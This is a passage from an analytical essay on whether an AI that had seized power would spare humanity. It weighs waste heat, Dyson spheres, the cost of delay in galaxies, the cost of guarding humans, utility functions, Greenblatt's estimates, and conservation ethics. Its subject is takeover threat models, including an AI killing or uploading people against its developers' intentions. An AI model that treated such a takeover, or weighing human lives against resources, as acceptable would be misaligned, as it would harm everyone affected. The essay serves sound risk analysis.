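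Ord warns that the limits on which galaxies can be reached depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and that some evidence casts doubt on this model. If the acceleration stopped, delay would put fewer galaxies out of reach, or none, and the starlight wasted meanwhile might be a greater loss than the galaxies.

### How industry kills without intent

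Industry can threaten even people who live far from the factories, partly because it produces heat. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up warming its surroundings. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated what happens to a planet whose energy use keeps growing. Giving up fossil fuels wouldn't solve the problem, because a fusion plant also adds heat, even though it emits no carbon dioxide.

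At present the effect is negligible. Human energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface, while the extra greenhouse effect adds 2.7. But if waste heat rises to *Q* watts per square metre, their model gives an average surface temperature of

*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q* / 238)^(1/4)

kelvin, where 288 K is roughly today's average and 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs per square metre. Solving for *Q* shows how far industry could grow before it crossed the danger points that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

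| Warming | What may follow | Waste heat (W/m²) | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 510 times | 9 |
| 12 K | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 | 1,050 times | 10 |
| 42 K | The planet starts losing its water | 172 | 4,300 times | 12 |

If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. An AI's industry might grow far faster. If its energy use doubled every month, it would cross the first danger point nine months after passing today's level, and three months later the oceans would be escaping to space, even if nobody intended it. Balbi and Lingam add that their formula probably understates the warming because it ignores changes in the atmosphere.

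Solar panels on the ground do less damage, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They warm the planet only by being darker than what they cover. By the same formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K and leave no light for plants. Power beamed down from collectors in space all becomes extra heat. A superintelligence could therefore spare Earth with the least sacrifice by using the energy somewhere else, and the delay would depend on how long it takes to move.

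Suppose a careless AI would build on Earth until its industry was 100,000 times the size of today's, and only then expand into space. A careful one expands into space at 100 times today's size, when waste heat has warmed the planet by about 1.2 K. The careful AI starts with a thousand times less industry, so it is about ten doublings behind. If industry doubles every three days, the delay is about a month. If it doubles once a year, the delay is about ten years, and the AI loses nearly two billionths of the galaxies it could have reached, a larger loss than Christiano or Greenblatt expects. Faster growth shortens the delay and reduces the loss, which is why the delay is only hours or days on MIRI's view.

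Ten doublings is probably too many, because the careful AI could send everything it built straight into space and might not need a large base on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels, which supplies the power to mine material for more panels, and so on. Their whole swarm uses less than a thousandth of the mass of the Sun's planets, so an AI wouldn't need to take Earth apart to build it. Christiano considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with what would be lost by delay. He also finds it much easier to imagine industry ruining the climate than a Dyson sphere shutting out the Sun.

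### Heat from a Dyson sphere

Yudkowsky's gap would restore the sunlight that a Dyson sphere blocks, but it would not reduce the heat the sphere gives off. An AI that used the Sun's power inside its sphere would have to radiate all of it away as infrared. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) explains that a complete sphere radiates exactly as much power as its star. The sphere's temperature falls with the square root of its radius. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it would be about 394 K, which is hotter than boiling water.

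If a sphere at Mercury's distance, where Armstrong and Sandberg put their swarm, radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Without a gap in the sphere, Earth would be dark but wouldn't freeze. With a gap, Earth would get sunlight as well as the infrared, and the doubled energy would warm it by about 55 K, well past the point where it starts losing its water.

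The gap would also have to be larger than Yudkowsky's arithmetic suggests, because his fraction treats the Sun as a point, when it is over a hundred times wider than Earth. For the Sun's whole disc to shine on the whole planet, a hole at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. It would let through 14 millionths of the Sun's output, some 30,000 times as much as Earth receives. An AI that never left the Solar System, and was as generous to us as we are to threatened species, might think that too much. It could recover most of the light with a second set of collectors around the edges of the beam, and a ring-shaped screen near Earth could block the infrared while letting sunlight through the middle. Both structures would be small compared with a Dyson sphere, but an AI would have to build them deliberately.

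A Dyson sphere larger than Earth's orbit needs no gap to let sunlight reach Earth, because the Sun and Earth are both inside it. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concludes that only a sphere of that kind could allow life on Earth to persist and keep solar cells cool enough to work well. But its inner surface would radiate heat back at the planet. A complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number for a sphere just beyond Earth's orbit. Each square metre of Earth would receive 1,360 watts from the sphere on top of an average of 340 from the Sun, which makes the total five times what it was before. Since temperature rises with the fourth root of the power received, a perfectly black planet would warm from 278 K to 416 K.

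Peters's alternative is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Mars. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, produce 4 per cent of the Sun's output as electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. Even that much warming would call for some way of controlling the planet's temperature. The 4 per cent is electricity and not the share of sunlight that the panels block. pv magazine, a solar industry publication, reports that they would cover 22 per cent of the sphere's surface, so they must convert about 18 per cent of the light that hits them:

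0.22 × 0.18 ≈ 0.04.

The 4 per cent limit depends partly on the warming and partly on how much material is available in the Solar System, and a superintelligence might overcome both constraints. Spreading 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon over 22 per cent of such a sphere gives a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, roughly as thick as an ordinary solar cell today. Armstrong and Sandberg think a mirror film could be as thin as a thousandth of a millimetre. A complete silicon sphere of that thickness, ten times as far from the Sun as Earth is, would need only about half as much silicon as Peters's partial one, not counting struts and wiring. It would warm Earth by only about 4 K, because its heat would be spread over such a large surface. Sending the energy out of the Solar System, or radiating waste heat mostly away from Earth, would reduce the warming further.

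If the AI could do none of this, the gap would greatly understate how much it would give up. A complete sphere at Earth's distance could turn at most about 25 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity, so an AI confined to one star would lose more than four-fifths of its available power by settling for 4 per cent.

For an AI that wants other galaxies, the weaker power station matters because it delays the launch. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the Sun's output becomes usable power, which would allow the probes to be launched in six hours. With Peters's 4 per cent, the same launch would take about two days, and the AI would lose a little under a trillionth of the reachable galaxies to the delay. But Armstrong and Sandberg's probes carry only a 30-gram machine to each galaxy. With a 500-tonne machine, their upper limit, even the quickest launch would take about 750 years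 at full power and over 6,000 at Peters's level. The AI would then lose about a millionth of the reachable galaxies to the delay, unless it settled a few nearby stars first and launched the rest of the probes from there.

### Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI could use fewer resources by preserving less. It might boil the oceans and keep people in sealed shelters, or keep only *uploads*, which are people's minds scanned and run on a computer. Greenblatt ranks the three options from most to least resource-intensive.

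| What the AI keeps | Share of its resources, by Greenblatt's estimate | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with people living on it | Probably under a billionth | Under five and a half years |
| People in shelters | Less than Earth, more than uploads | Anywhere in between |
| Uploads only | About a trillionth, possibly less | About two days |

In shelters, unlike on a habitable Earth, the AI would have to provide more room and food for each extra person. If housing all eight billion people took three days of its entire industrial output, the delay would lose it about 1.5 trillionths of the galaxies it could reach, a tenth of what it would lose from a month's delay. Housing a thousand people would take almost none of its output, so an AI whose concern for humans doesn't grow with their number would have a reason to house only that many.

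Uploads take up little room. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain, and describe a diamond memory that stores each bit in a single carbon atom. At that density, storing everybody alive would take about 130 grams of diamond. At the density of DNA, which already exists in nature, it would take about 7 kilograms. Running the minds also needs power, but even at 100 watts each they would use no more than living bodies do. The AI's main loss is probably the time it takes to scan eight billion brains. To keep the loss near a trillionth, the AI can't let scanning delay its expansion by more than about two days.

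Greenblatt counts uploading as death for anyone who would object to it after thinking it over.

### The cost of standing guard

An AI that leaves people alive also risks them building a rival. Nate Soares thinks it would be much easier to take humans apart for materials than to build a monitoring system that reliably catches every attempt, even with some people trying to defeat the system.

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, disagreed. He argued that several superintelligent AI guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans themselves, because the guards would be more copies of systems already running throughout the AI's society. The energy figures support him. If the guards used ten kilowatts per person, a hundred times what a human body uses, the total for everyone would be 80 terawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Shulman also thinks the AI would need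 few resources to let people leave the Solar System and move beyond a low level of technology.

Most of the AI's expected loss may instead come from the chance that the guards fail. If people had one chance in a billion of building a rival that took half of everything, the AI would expect to lose half a billionth of its resources, as much as it would lose by waiting nearly three years. For this loss to be smaller than that from a month's delay, the chance would have to be below about one in 33 billion. Christiano thinks that is achievable. He says that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

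The risk that surviving humans build a rival superintelligence depends largely on when the AI has to decide whether to keep them alive. A rival needs chips, electricity and a good deal of computing time, all of which an AI with effectively all power would control. Soares's worry is more serious earlier, while people still run their own data centres and power stations and the AI can't be sure of winning. Uploads pose the least danger because they can do nothing without the computers they run on, so the options that take the least time are also the easiest to guard.

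### Assumptions that move the price most

The AI would lose several thousand times less from an hour's delay than from a year's, but other assumptions matter far more. The calculation so far assumes that the AI values a galaxy equally whenever it gets there and has no competitors. Below is what it would lose from a one-month delay if either assumption were wrong.

| Assumption | Cost of one month's delay |
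|---|---|
| A patient AI with no rivals | 0.000000000015 |
| Alien civilisations, on average a billion light years apart, are also spreading | 0.00000000025 |
| The AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait | 0.0008 |
| An equally strong AI, doubling every month, does not pause | 0.33 |

The alien row assumes that civilisations spread at close to the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first. This makes the share of resources lost about seventeen times larger, but still well under a billionth.

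Impatience matters far more. Economists often use discount rates above 1 per cent a year for public projects, and an AI with a rate of just 1 per cent would lose 50 million times as much from a month's delay as a patient one would. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a slight wish to keep humans alive might not save them, but he doubts that an impatient AI would be in charge. Such an AI would have less to gain from a takeover, particularly a slow one, and more reason to accept a deal people offered it now.

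In the last row, two AIs start out equal and double every month. One pauses for a month to spare Earth while the other keeps growing. The pausing AI is then half the size of its rival, so if they divide the galaxies in proportion to their strength, it gets a third of them instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. This is why Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If both AIs paused for the month, neither would fall behind, and the loss for each would return to about one part in 66 billion. How much an AI gives up by keeping people alive may therefore depend less on physics than on whether AIs can make agreements with each other that hold.

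## Whether slight concern is enough to make an AI pay

An AI that likes having people around might still prefer to keep the resources needed to preserve them, even if it is patient, has no rivals and would need only a billionth of its resources or less. That share is small enough to make premise 4 seem obvious, but a billionth of the galaxies such an AI could reach is about four galaxies, or a trillion stars.

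### Peaches and apples

A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research called it a fallacy to infer a slight share of resources from "slight caring". Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 just eats peaches, rather than buying apples 1 per cent of the time or giving them 1 per cent of the pantry. Even a person who likes some variety may rotate among their five favourite fruits and never eat apples, their tenth favourite.

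The commenter argued that a slight preference for saving Earth would be enough only if the AI also had something else, such as sharply diminishing returns from everything else it could do with galaxies, or a strong drive for variety. Greenblatt had listed a few special reasons why a small motive might not be enough. The commenter thought he had this backwards and that small motives fail by default.

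The same commenter imagined a model whose choices are partly random. It replaces each galaxy with something it likes, and "a preserved Earth" is one of the options. Suppose it picks Earth one time in a thousand. With 4.13 billion galaxies to fill, it would pick Earth about four million times. But if preserving Earth takes four steps, and the model chooses afresh at each one, it completes the plan with a probability of

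(1/1000)⁴ = 10⁻¹²

per galaxy, so it most likely never preserves Earth at all. A model could sincerely say that it would sometimes save Earth and never do it. The example requires an AI that keeps changing its mind, however, which would be an odd weakness in one that can settle galaxies.

### Two utility functions

The commenter and Greenblatt mean different things by concern. *Relative concern* for something is a willingness to spend a fixed fraction of one's resources on it, while *absolute concern* is a willingness to give up only a fixed amount of other value for it. Neither the fraction nor the amount changes as one gets richer. A utility function, which gives each outcome a score that the agent tries to maximise, makes the difference exact.

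Suppose an AI divides its resources *R* between its own projects, *x*, and humans, *h*. An AI with relative concern might have the utility function

*U* = (1 − *a*) ln *x* + *a* ln *h*.

The logarithms mean that doubling either amount always adds the same value, so each further galaxy is worth less than the last. The AI does best when moving a little more from one use to the other gains nothing, which happens when

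(1 − *a*) / *x* = *a* / *h*, so that *h* = *aR*.

The AI devotes the share *a* of its resources to humans whether it owns one star or every galaxy it can reach. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of its resources, *a* must be at least a billionth. An AI that owned every galaxy it could reach and had an *a* of one trillionth would set aside about a billion stars for humans, which is a thousandth of what they would need.

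An AI with absolute concern might instead have the utility function

*U* = *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the number of galaxies it gets and *b* is a bonus it receives only if humans survive. Every galaxy is worth the same as the last. If saving humans takes a share *c* of its resources, the AI saves them only if *b* is greater than *cR*. The table compares an AI whose *a* is two billionths with one whose *b* is worth one galaxy, when survival takes a billionth of what they can reach.

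| Galaxies within reach | Cost of human survival | Most the relative AI pays | Most the absolute AI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 stars | 500 stars | 1 galaxy |
| 1 million | 0.001 galaxies | 0.002 galaxies | 1 galaxy |
| 1 billion | 1 galaxy | 2 galaxies | 1 galaxy |
| 4.13 billion | 4.13 galaxies | 8.26 galaxies | 1 galaxy |

The relative AI saves humanity in every row. The absolute AI readily saves humanity when it can reach only one galaxy, is indifferent when it can reach a billion, and lets everyone die when it can reach 4.13 billion, although it cares about people the same amount each time. Its choice changes because most of the loss from saving humanity comes from delay, which takes away a share of whatever it could have reached, so the loss grows with the number of galaxies. If it only had to leave one star alone, it would lose the same amount however many galaxies it could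 reach.

Preserving humanity may take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could reach. A billionth corresponds to a delay of five and a half years, and Greenblatt and Paul Christiano expect a delay closer to a month. Even so, an AI that can reach 4.13 billion galaxies loses about 6,000 stars for every second it waits. It would wait up to 16 months if it valued humanity at one galaxy, but less than a thousandth of a second if it valued humanity at one star.

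An AI's absolute concern for people is easy to overrate. A reader on Redwood Research's site described an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing everyone would lose it 8 billion points, far more than the Solar System is worth to it, so the reader supposed that it would slow its industry down to spare people. But 8 billion points is only 8 million stars, and the AI would lose that many by delaying for a little over 20 minutes. To wait a month, it would have to value each person as much as two stars.

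Another commenter worked with computing power instead of stars. They roughly estimated that keeping one person minimally comfortable takes about a hundred times that person's weight in matter, which could do as much computing in a second as all of today's computers in 3 billion years. They concluded that no AI that had seized power against its developers' intentions would keep people in biological bodies. But at eight tonnes per person, eight billion people would need only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. That tiny share matters to an AI with relative concern, while the enormous loss of computing matters to one with absolute concern.

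### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt replied that he had meant relative concern. By slight caring, he means being willing to use between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on humans, even after learning how much those resources could achieve. He calls the peaches-and-apples kind a "slight preference" and agrees that the vastness of the universe could outweigh it. He suggested that sparing Earth would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. A commenter agreed that this was a small fraction but still thought the delay mattered a lot, because the AI would lose so many galaxies.

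He also denied that his view depends on diminishing returns or a taste for variety. A third utility function supports him. Suppose an AI scores *x* if humans die out and *x*(1 + *s*) if they survive, much as someone might enjoy everything they own slightly less after a friend's death. It saves humans if

(1 − *c*)(1 + *s*) > 1,

which for small numbers means roughly that *s* is greater than *c*. Each galaxy is worth as much as the last, yet the AI will still give up a fixed share of them. Human survival must matter more to it the more it owns, though, and nobody has explained why an AI should come to value people in that way.

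Greenblatt cites people as evidence that this sort of concern is natural. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts mainly by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when leaving them alone would require giving up so little. He concedes that an agent that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the humans already using some of it. Christiano similarly allowed, in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, that some utilitarians, at least before reflecting, might "help" people in a way most of those people would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this unusual.

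The galaxy example is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it seems, because hardly anybody's concern for eight billion people is slight. Many people also follow a rule against killing that doesn't depend on what they would gain. A fairer test would use something people care about only a little, such as the snail in the flooded cave. Many people would probably accept the snail's extinction in exchange for a galaxy, including some who would have given a dollar to save the snail. If so, slight concern in humans can also be limited to an absolute amount.

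### Which kind conservation shows

If people had relative concern for other species, their spending on those species would rise in proportion to their wealth. World spending on biodiversity grew at least as fast as economic output between 2015–17 and 2019, though partly because the later estimate counted more kinds of spending. Surveys suggest otherwise. Subroy and colleagues found that a country's wealth made no significant difference to what its households said they would pay. If that is right, richer households are offering a smaller share of their income.

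Even if humanity as a whole spent a constant share of its income on wildlife, that would not show that individuals have relative concern. If one person in a thousand gave a tenth of their income to wildlife and everyone else gave nothing, humanity would spend a ten-thousandth of its income on wildlife however rich it became, although nobody had slight concern. The Welsh red kite experiment suggests that real giving is partly like this, since many people who said they would contribute would have given nothing. A society can spend as a single agent with relative concern would, simply because each member controls their own money.

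Human wealth has also never varied enough to settle the question. A person who becomes a thousand times richer eventually runs out of things they badly want, so it is easy to keep giving away the same share. An AI that started with Earth's industry and ended with billions of galaxies would grow richer by a far larger factor than any human donor has. If it wanted as many copies of something as possible, it wouldn't run out of uses for those galaxies.

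### What training might produce

The commenter who brought up the peaches accepted that relative concern describes some human behaviour and also fits "parliaments of subagents", their term for a mind with several drives that have different aims. They thought it was a bad fit for generic agents made by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

Whether Christiano's jumble of preferences can help humans depends on how those drives share power. Imagine an AI with ten thousand equally strong drives, one of them kind. If each drive controlled a ten-thousandth of the galaxies, the kind one would have far more than human survival requires. If all the drives voted on how to use each galaxy, the kind one would be outvoted every time. Christiano's calculation treats a preference's weight as its share of the AI's resources, so it applies only to the first arrangement.

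Dividing the galaxies among the drives might not be enough either. Another commenter suggested that an AI might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cared about people. If there were more than a billion of them and the AI treated them equally, each would get less than a billionth of the galaxies.

One reply to Greenblatt called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human insensitivity to scope, because that would damage its general abilities. Greenblatt thought it plausible that a superintelligence would not value matter in proportion to how much it controls, and said its preferences might be very inhuman in other ways. The argument about damaged abilities seems too strong, because an AI that values the logarithm of the number of galaxies it controls still prefers more to fewer and can be just as good at getting them. It differs mainly in which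 gambles it takes. It would refuse a coin toss that would leave it with either three times its present resources or a tenth of them. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would accept, because the toss leaves it 55 per cent better off on average. Developers who rewarded bold bets might therefore train away the logarithmic preference, and developers who rewarded caution might strengthen it.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends rewarding caution, for a different reason. It proposes that companies train AIs to get less and less value from each extra dollar, so that an AI with bad aims would take a small, reliable payment over a risky rebellion. Its running example is an AI that values a wealth of *w* dollars at

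*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

This AI would rather have a 51 per cent chance of $394 than a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe. Once it has $10,000, it has all but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the value it could ever get from money. It would lose almost nothing by giving up four galaxies, so it would give them up to save humanity if it also had a separate wish, however faint, for people to survive. It would become more willing to save humans as it grew richer, the reverse of what happens with *U* = *x* + *b*.

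Training could fail to produce these preferences. *Risk-Averse AIs* admits that an AI might learn caution from the modest gambles that developers can offer it and still gamble on world domination. It suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, which is still far less than the value of controlling a universe. An AI that did learn to be cautious at those stakes would usually take its payment and leave humans in charge, unless it was almost certain that a takeover would succeed. AIs that seize power are therefore less likely than others to have the preferences that would make them generous afterwards.

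### Impatience and neglected priorities

Relative concern can also fail if the AI is impatient. An AI willing to give up a millionth for humans, which is far more than Greenblatt's minimum, would wait a month for them only if its discount rate were below about 0.0012 per cent a year. Greenblatt adds that several preferences could have the same effect without looking like impatience.

One of them might be a habit of budgeting from current income. A billionth of today's world output is $115,000 a year, far too little to pay for halting the planet's industry. An AI that set aside a billionth of what it produced each year would have almost nothing for humans in the early years, when its factories were most likely to kill them. To save them, it would have to count the galaxies it expected to own later as present wealth.

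An AI might also want to keep people alive and have the resources to do it, but still fail to do it. Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of fulfilling extremely small priorities that are unrelated to their other work. For example, people don't fill in forms to donate a millionth of their income. He thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI that understands its own motives, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion may be better placed to act on small priorities. It could assign copies of itself to the problem, and their work would use far less than a billionth of the resources it expected to own.

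Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. He thinks AIs that defy people today have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and that a more capable AI may fail in similar ways. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upends its understanding of the world and shocks it into killing everyone, even at great loss and risk to itself. Such an AI might have had relative concern for humans the day before.

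### Greenblatt's estimates

In notes he calls low-effort, Greenblatt makes a chain of guesses about what would follow a takeover. He allows for these problems and for races between several AIs.

| Given an AI takeover | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive | 85% |
| Something stops a small motive from being enough | 20% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people | 25% |
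| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead, or something as bad, causes extinction | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industry does not | 5% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 25% |
| Share of people who die, on average | 50% |

The first two rows give a chance of

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

that a small motive exists and suffices, which Greenblatt rounds to 70 per cent. He then lowers the 20 per cent to 15, because some AIs would have a much larger motive that could overcome impatience or competition. The last row combines a 25 per cent chance of extinction with his guess that about 35 per cent of people would die in the other cases:

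0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The commenter with the peaches believes that small motives usually fail. If the chance of failure is 80 per cent instead of 20, the result falls from 68 per cent to 17. Greenblatt counts a motive only if the AI would actually give up a small share of its resources, so someone who expected absolute concern should lower his 85 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive, and could leave the 20 per cent chance of failure unchanged.

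The 85 per cent also includes AIs that keep humans alive only for a reward from some other powerful being. In a later comment on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive at only about 35 per cent. The commenter he was answering called that high but "not crazy". By then he had also become somewhat less optimistic about industry, giving a chance of about 35 per cent that it would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them. Conservation is evidence only about the AI's own concern. Keeping his 20 per cent allowance for failure, the chance that such concern exists and is enough comes to

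0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28.

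## Saving a species and saving its members

An AI that cared enough to act might still care about humanity as a species rather than about individual people. Conservationists usually try to preserve a species or population, and most accept that some animals will have to die for it. Johnson, Adams and colleagues defend this priority in *Consequences Matter* (2019). They think conservationists should minimise harm to individual animals, but consider a focus on collectives central to any meaningful definition of conservation.

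### Shooting one owl to save another

The northern spotted owl lives in the old forests of the Pacific coast of North America. The US government listed it as threatened in 1990, mainly because loggers were felling those forests. It now also competes with the barred owl, which is native to the east of the continent and spread west during the twentieth century. The barred owl is larger and more aggressive, eats a wider range of prey, and drives spotted owls off their territories.

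Biologists led by David Wiens of the US Geological Survey tested whether shooting barred owls would help spotted owls. They killed 2,485 barred owls in parts of five study areas and left the other parts alone. Spotted owl numbers then fell by 0.2 per cent a year where the team had removed barred owls and by 12.1 per cent a year where it had not. Over a decade, a population would lose 2 per cent of its birds at the first rate and nearly three-quarters at the second.

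In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to do the same across Washington, Oregon and California for 30 years. Trained shooters lure barred owls with recorded calls and kill them with shotguns. The plan allows them to kill up to about 450,000 birds in total, or 15,000 a year, which the agency estimates is less than half a per cent of the barred owl population. Animal welfare groups sued, and in October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution by Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana to cancel the plan. The plan permits the killing but doesn't require it, so the number killed depends on which agencies, tribes and landowners take part and can fund it.

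A barred owl presumably suffers as much from a shotgun wound as a spotted owl would. The agency prefers one bird to the other because of its species. *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)*, a set of notes on an essay by the philosopher Holmes Rolston, gives similar cases. Conservationists killed hundreds of rabbits on an island to protect a plant once thought extinct, and the US National Park Service lets hundreds of elk starve every year, which it would not tolerate if they were grizzly bears.

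### Whether anyone can owe a species anything

Rolston thinks such choices can be right. In *Duties to Endangered Species* (Rolston, 1995), he describes a species as a historical lineage that passes through individual organisms and outlasts them. When one rhododendron dies, another replaces it, and the species needs this turnover to adapt. The death of the last Chapman's rhododendron would end a lineage many millennia old. Rolston calls this "superkilling", because it kills a form of life as well as the plants that carry it. He concludes that protecting the species matters more than protecting the individual.

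He says people may override the duty for pests and disease organisms, and that they have no duty to the species itself to prevent a natural extinction, which usually makes room for something new. But the duty doesn't depend on usefulness. It even covers the tidal shore beggar's-tick, a rare weed with clinging seeds that looks much like its common relatives and whose extinction "might be good riddance" as far as people are concerned.

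In "Why Do Species Matter?" (1981), Lilly-Marlene Russow denied that species matter in themselves. She argued that people who say they admire the tiger admire the grace of particular tigers, and that rarity makes a difference because people have fewer chances to see a rare animal. In "Appreciating the Forest from the Trees" (Blog of the APA, 2023), Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen object that a wolverine may be just as hard to see as a member of an endangered species without having the same special value. They think a species can be beautiful as a whole, as a piece of music is beautiful beyond its separate notes. Each member plays a larger part in the species when fewer remain, so seeing one of the last is like hearing the final notes of a performance. An AI that valued humanity in this way might find each human more precious after most of the others had died.

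Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, also looked to aesthetics. According to Oxford University Press's summary, his essay "Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism" asks why anyone should preserve species beyond their known uses. Sober rejects the arguments that a species may turn out to be useful, that each extinction is a step towards disaster, and that wild things are better than domesticated ones. He doesn't think environmentalists need to give up the ordinary concern for individuals, and suggests that they value nature somewhat as people value art. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replies that the argument from unknown uses is about probability. If one untested plant in a thousand contains a valuable drug, destroying all thousand destroys the drug, even if nobody knew which plant contained it.

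Most of this debate is about other species, but Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, ask whether *Homo sapiens* has interests beyond those of individual humans. They doubt it, but they consider what such interests would be. A species seems to do well if it lasts a long time, has many members and can adapt. A wolf does well by running with its pack and avoiding injury, but the species *Canis lupus* has neither a pack nor a body. Sandler and Crane compare a species' future members to a person's future cells. Someone can care about a woman without caring about each of her future cells, and could similarly care about *Homo sapiens* without caring about each human.

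### Rights, compassion and the cull

Tom Regan, who argued that animals have rights, thought conservationists often protected the right animals for the wrong reason. In a passage reproduced in *Tom Regan on Endangered Species* (2012), he says people should save a rare animal from poachers because of its own claims, which a common animal has too. He worried that campaigns for endangered species teach people to think trapping plentiful animals is harmless.

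The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) explains that in 1980 the philosopher J. Baird Callicott located all intrinsic value in the community of living things and valued its members only for what they contribute to it. On this view, people ought to cull a white-tailed deer if protecting the community requires it. Critics pointed out that humans are also members of the community, and Regan called the view "environmental fascism". Callicott later allowed that individuals have intrinsic value, and he gave priority to duties arising from older and closer communities, such as a family or a society. That priority protects people from other people who accept his theory, but it offers much less protection from an AI that belongs to none of those communities.

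The *compassionate conservation* movement wants conservationists to stop deliberately harming sentient animals. In *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, Wallach, Batavia and colleagues (2020) argue that all sentient beings are persons and nobody should use them merely as a means. As they describe it, their critics reason that (1) the goal of conservation is to protect biodiversity, (2) whatever is necessary for that goal is acceptable, and (3) killing animals is sometimes necessary, so killing them can be acceptable. Wallach and colleagues observe that the critics restrict the second step to *nonhuman* animals without saying so, since none of them would accept killing people to protect a native bird. They also dispute the third step, because few lethal programmes rest on good evidence and some have made extinction more likely.

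Johnson and colleagues reply that refusing to kill can be worse for animals too. On Gough Island in the South Atlantic, introduced mice eat nearly two million seabird chicks a year, apparently causing severe suffering and pushing some species towards extinction. In Australia, thousands of feral horses have starved where nobody culled them. Johnson and colleagues also argue that a conservationist who tries to limit an animal's suffering isn't treating it *merely* as a means. This is weak reassurance for the animal, since the conservationist still kills it.

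Concern for individuals can support a cull, as on Gough Island, where someone who cared only about suffering might kill the mice to spare the chicks. The owl plan is harder to defend on those grounds. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species* rejects similar killings in Europe, where conservationists shoot ruddy ducks to protect the rarer white-headed duck. It argues that a world with few white-headed ducks is no worse than one with many, because a species has no wellbeing.

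### Replacing every member

Suppose biologists store cells from every living member of a rare rhinoceros species. They then kill all the animals painlessly, breed the same number of new ones from the cells, and release them into the same forest. Assume the technique works perfectly and the new animals learn to live as the old ones did. Have the biologists saved the species?

Regan would say that they violated the rights of every rhinoceros they killed, and that breeding more did not make up for it. On Russow's account of beauty, the forest would hold as many impressive animals as before. The species would also be as numerous and adaptable as it was, and those are the interests Sandler and Crane think it could have.

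Rolston's answer is less obvious. He holds that people can preserve a species only in its habitat, because a zoo merely locks up individuals and cuts them off from natural selection. He would therefore deny that the cells in the freezer were the species. But once the new animals were back in the forest, the lineage would have resumed with the same genes. He could call the killing pointless and the interruption dangerous, but he could hardly call it superkilling.

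If people took the place of the rhinoceroses, eight billion would die and machines would raise eight billion children from their stored cells. *Homo sapiens* would have the same numbers and genes, but everyone who was alive at the start would be dead. Few people would say that humanity had come through this safely. Those who would say it of the rhinoceros value the rhinoceros in a way they would not want to be valued themselves.

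### How small a population can be

A species can continue with far fewer members than it has now. Its *minimum viable population* is the smallest population judged likely to persist for a stated time. That number depends on the length of time, the acceptable risk of extinction, and how often the species suffers fires, epidemics or bad breeding years.

The best-known rule of thumb comes from genetics. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs an *effective size* of 50 to avoid serious harm from inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep its ability to evolve. Effective size is the size of an idealised population, mating at random, that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the headcount, because some animals never breed and others have many offspring. With an effective size of *Nₑ*, the share of variation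 left after *t* generations is

(1 − 1 / 2*Nₑ*)^*t*,

if no new mutations arise.

| Effective size | Lost per generation | Left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 95% |

Franklin chose 500 because he estimated that new mutations would then replace variation about as fast as chance removed it.

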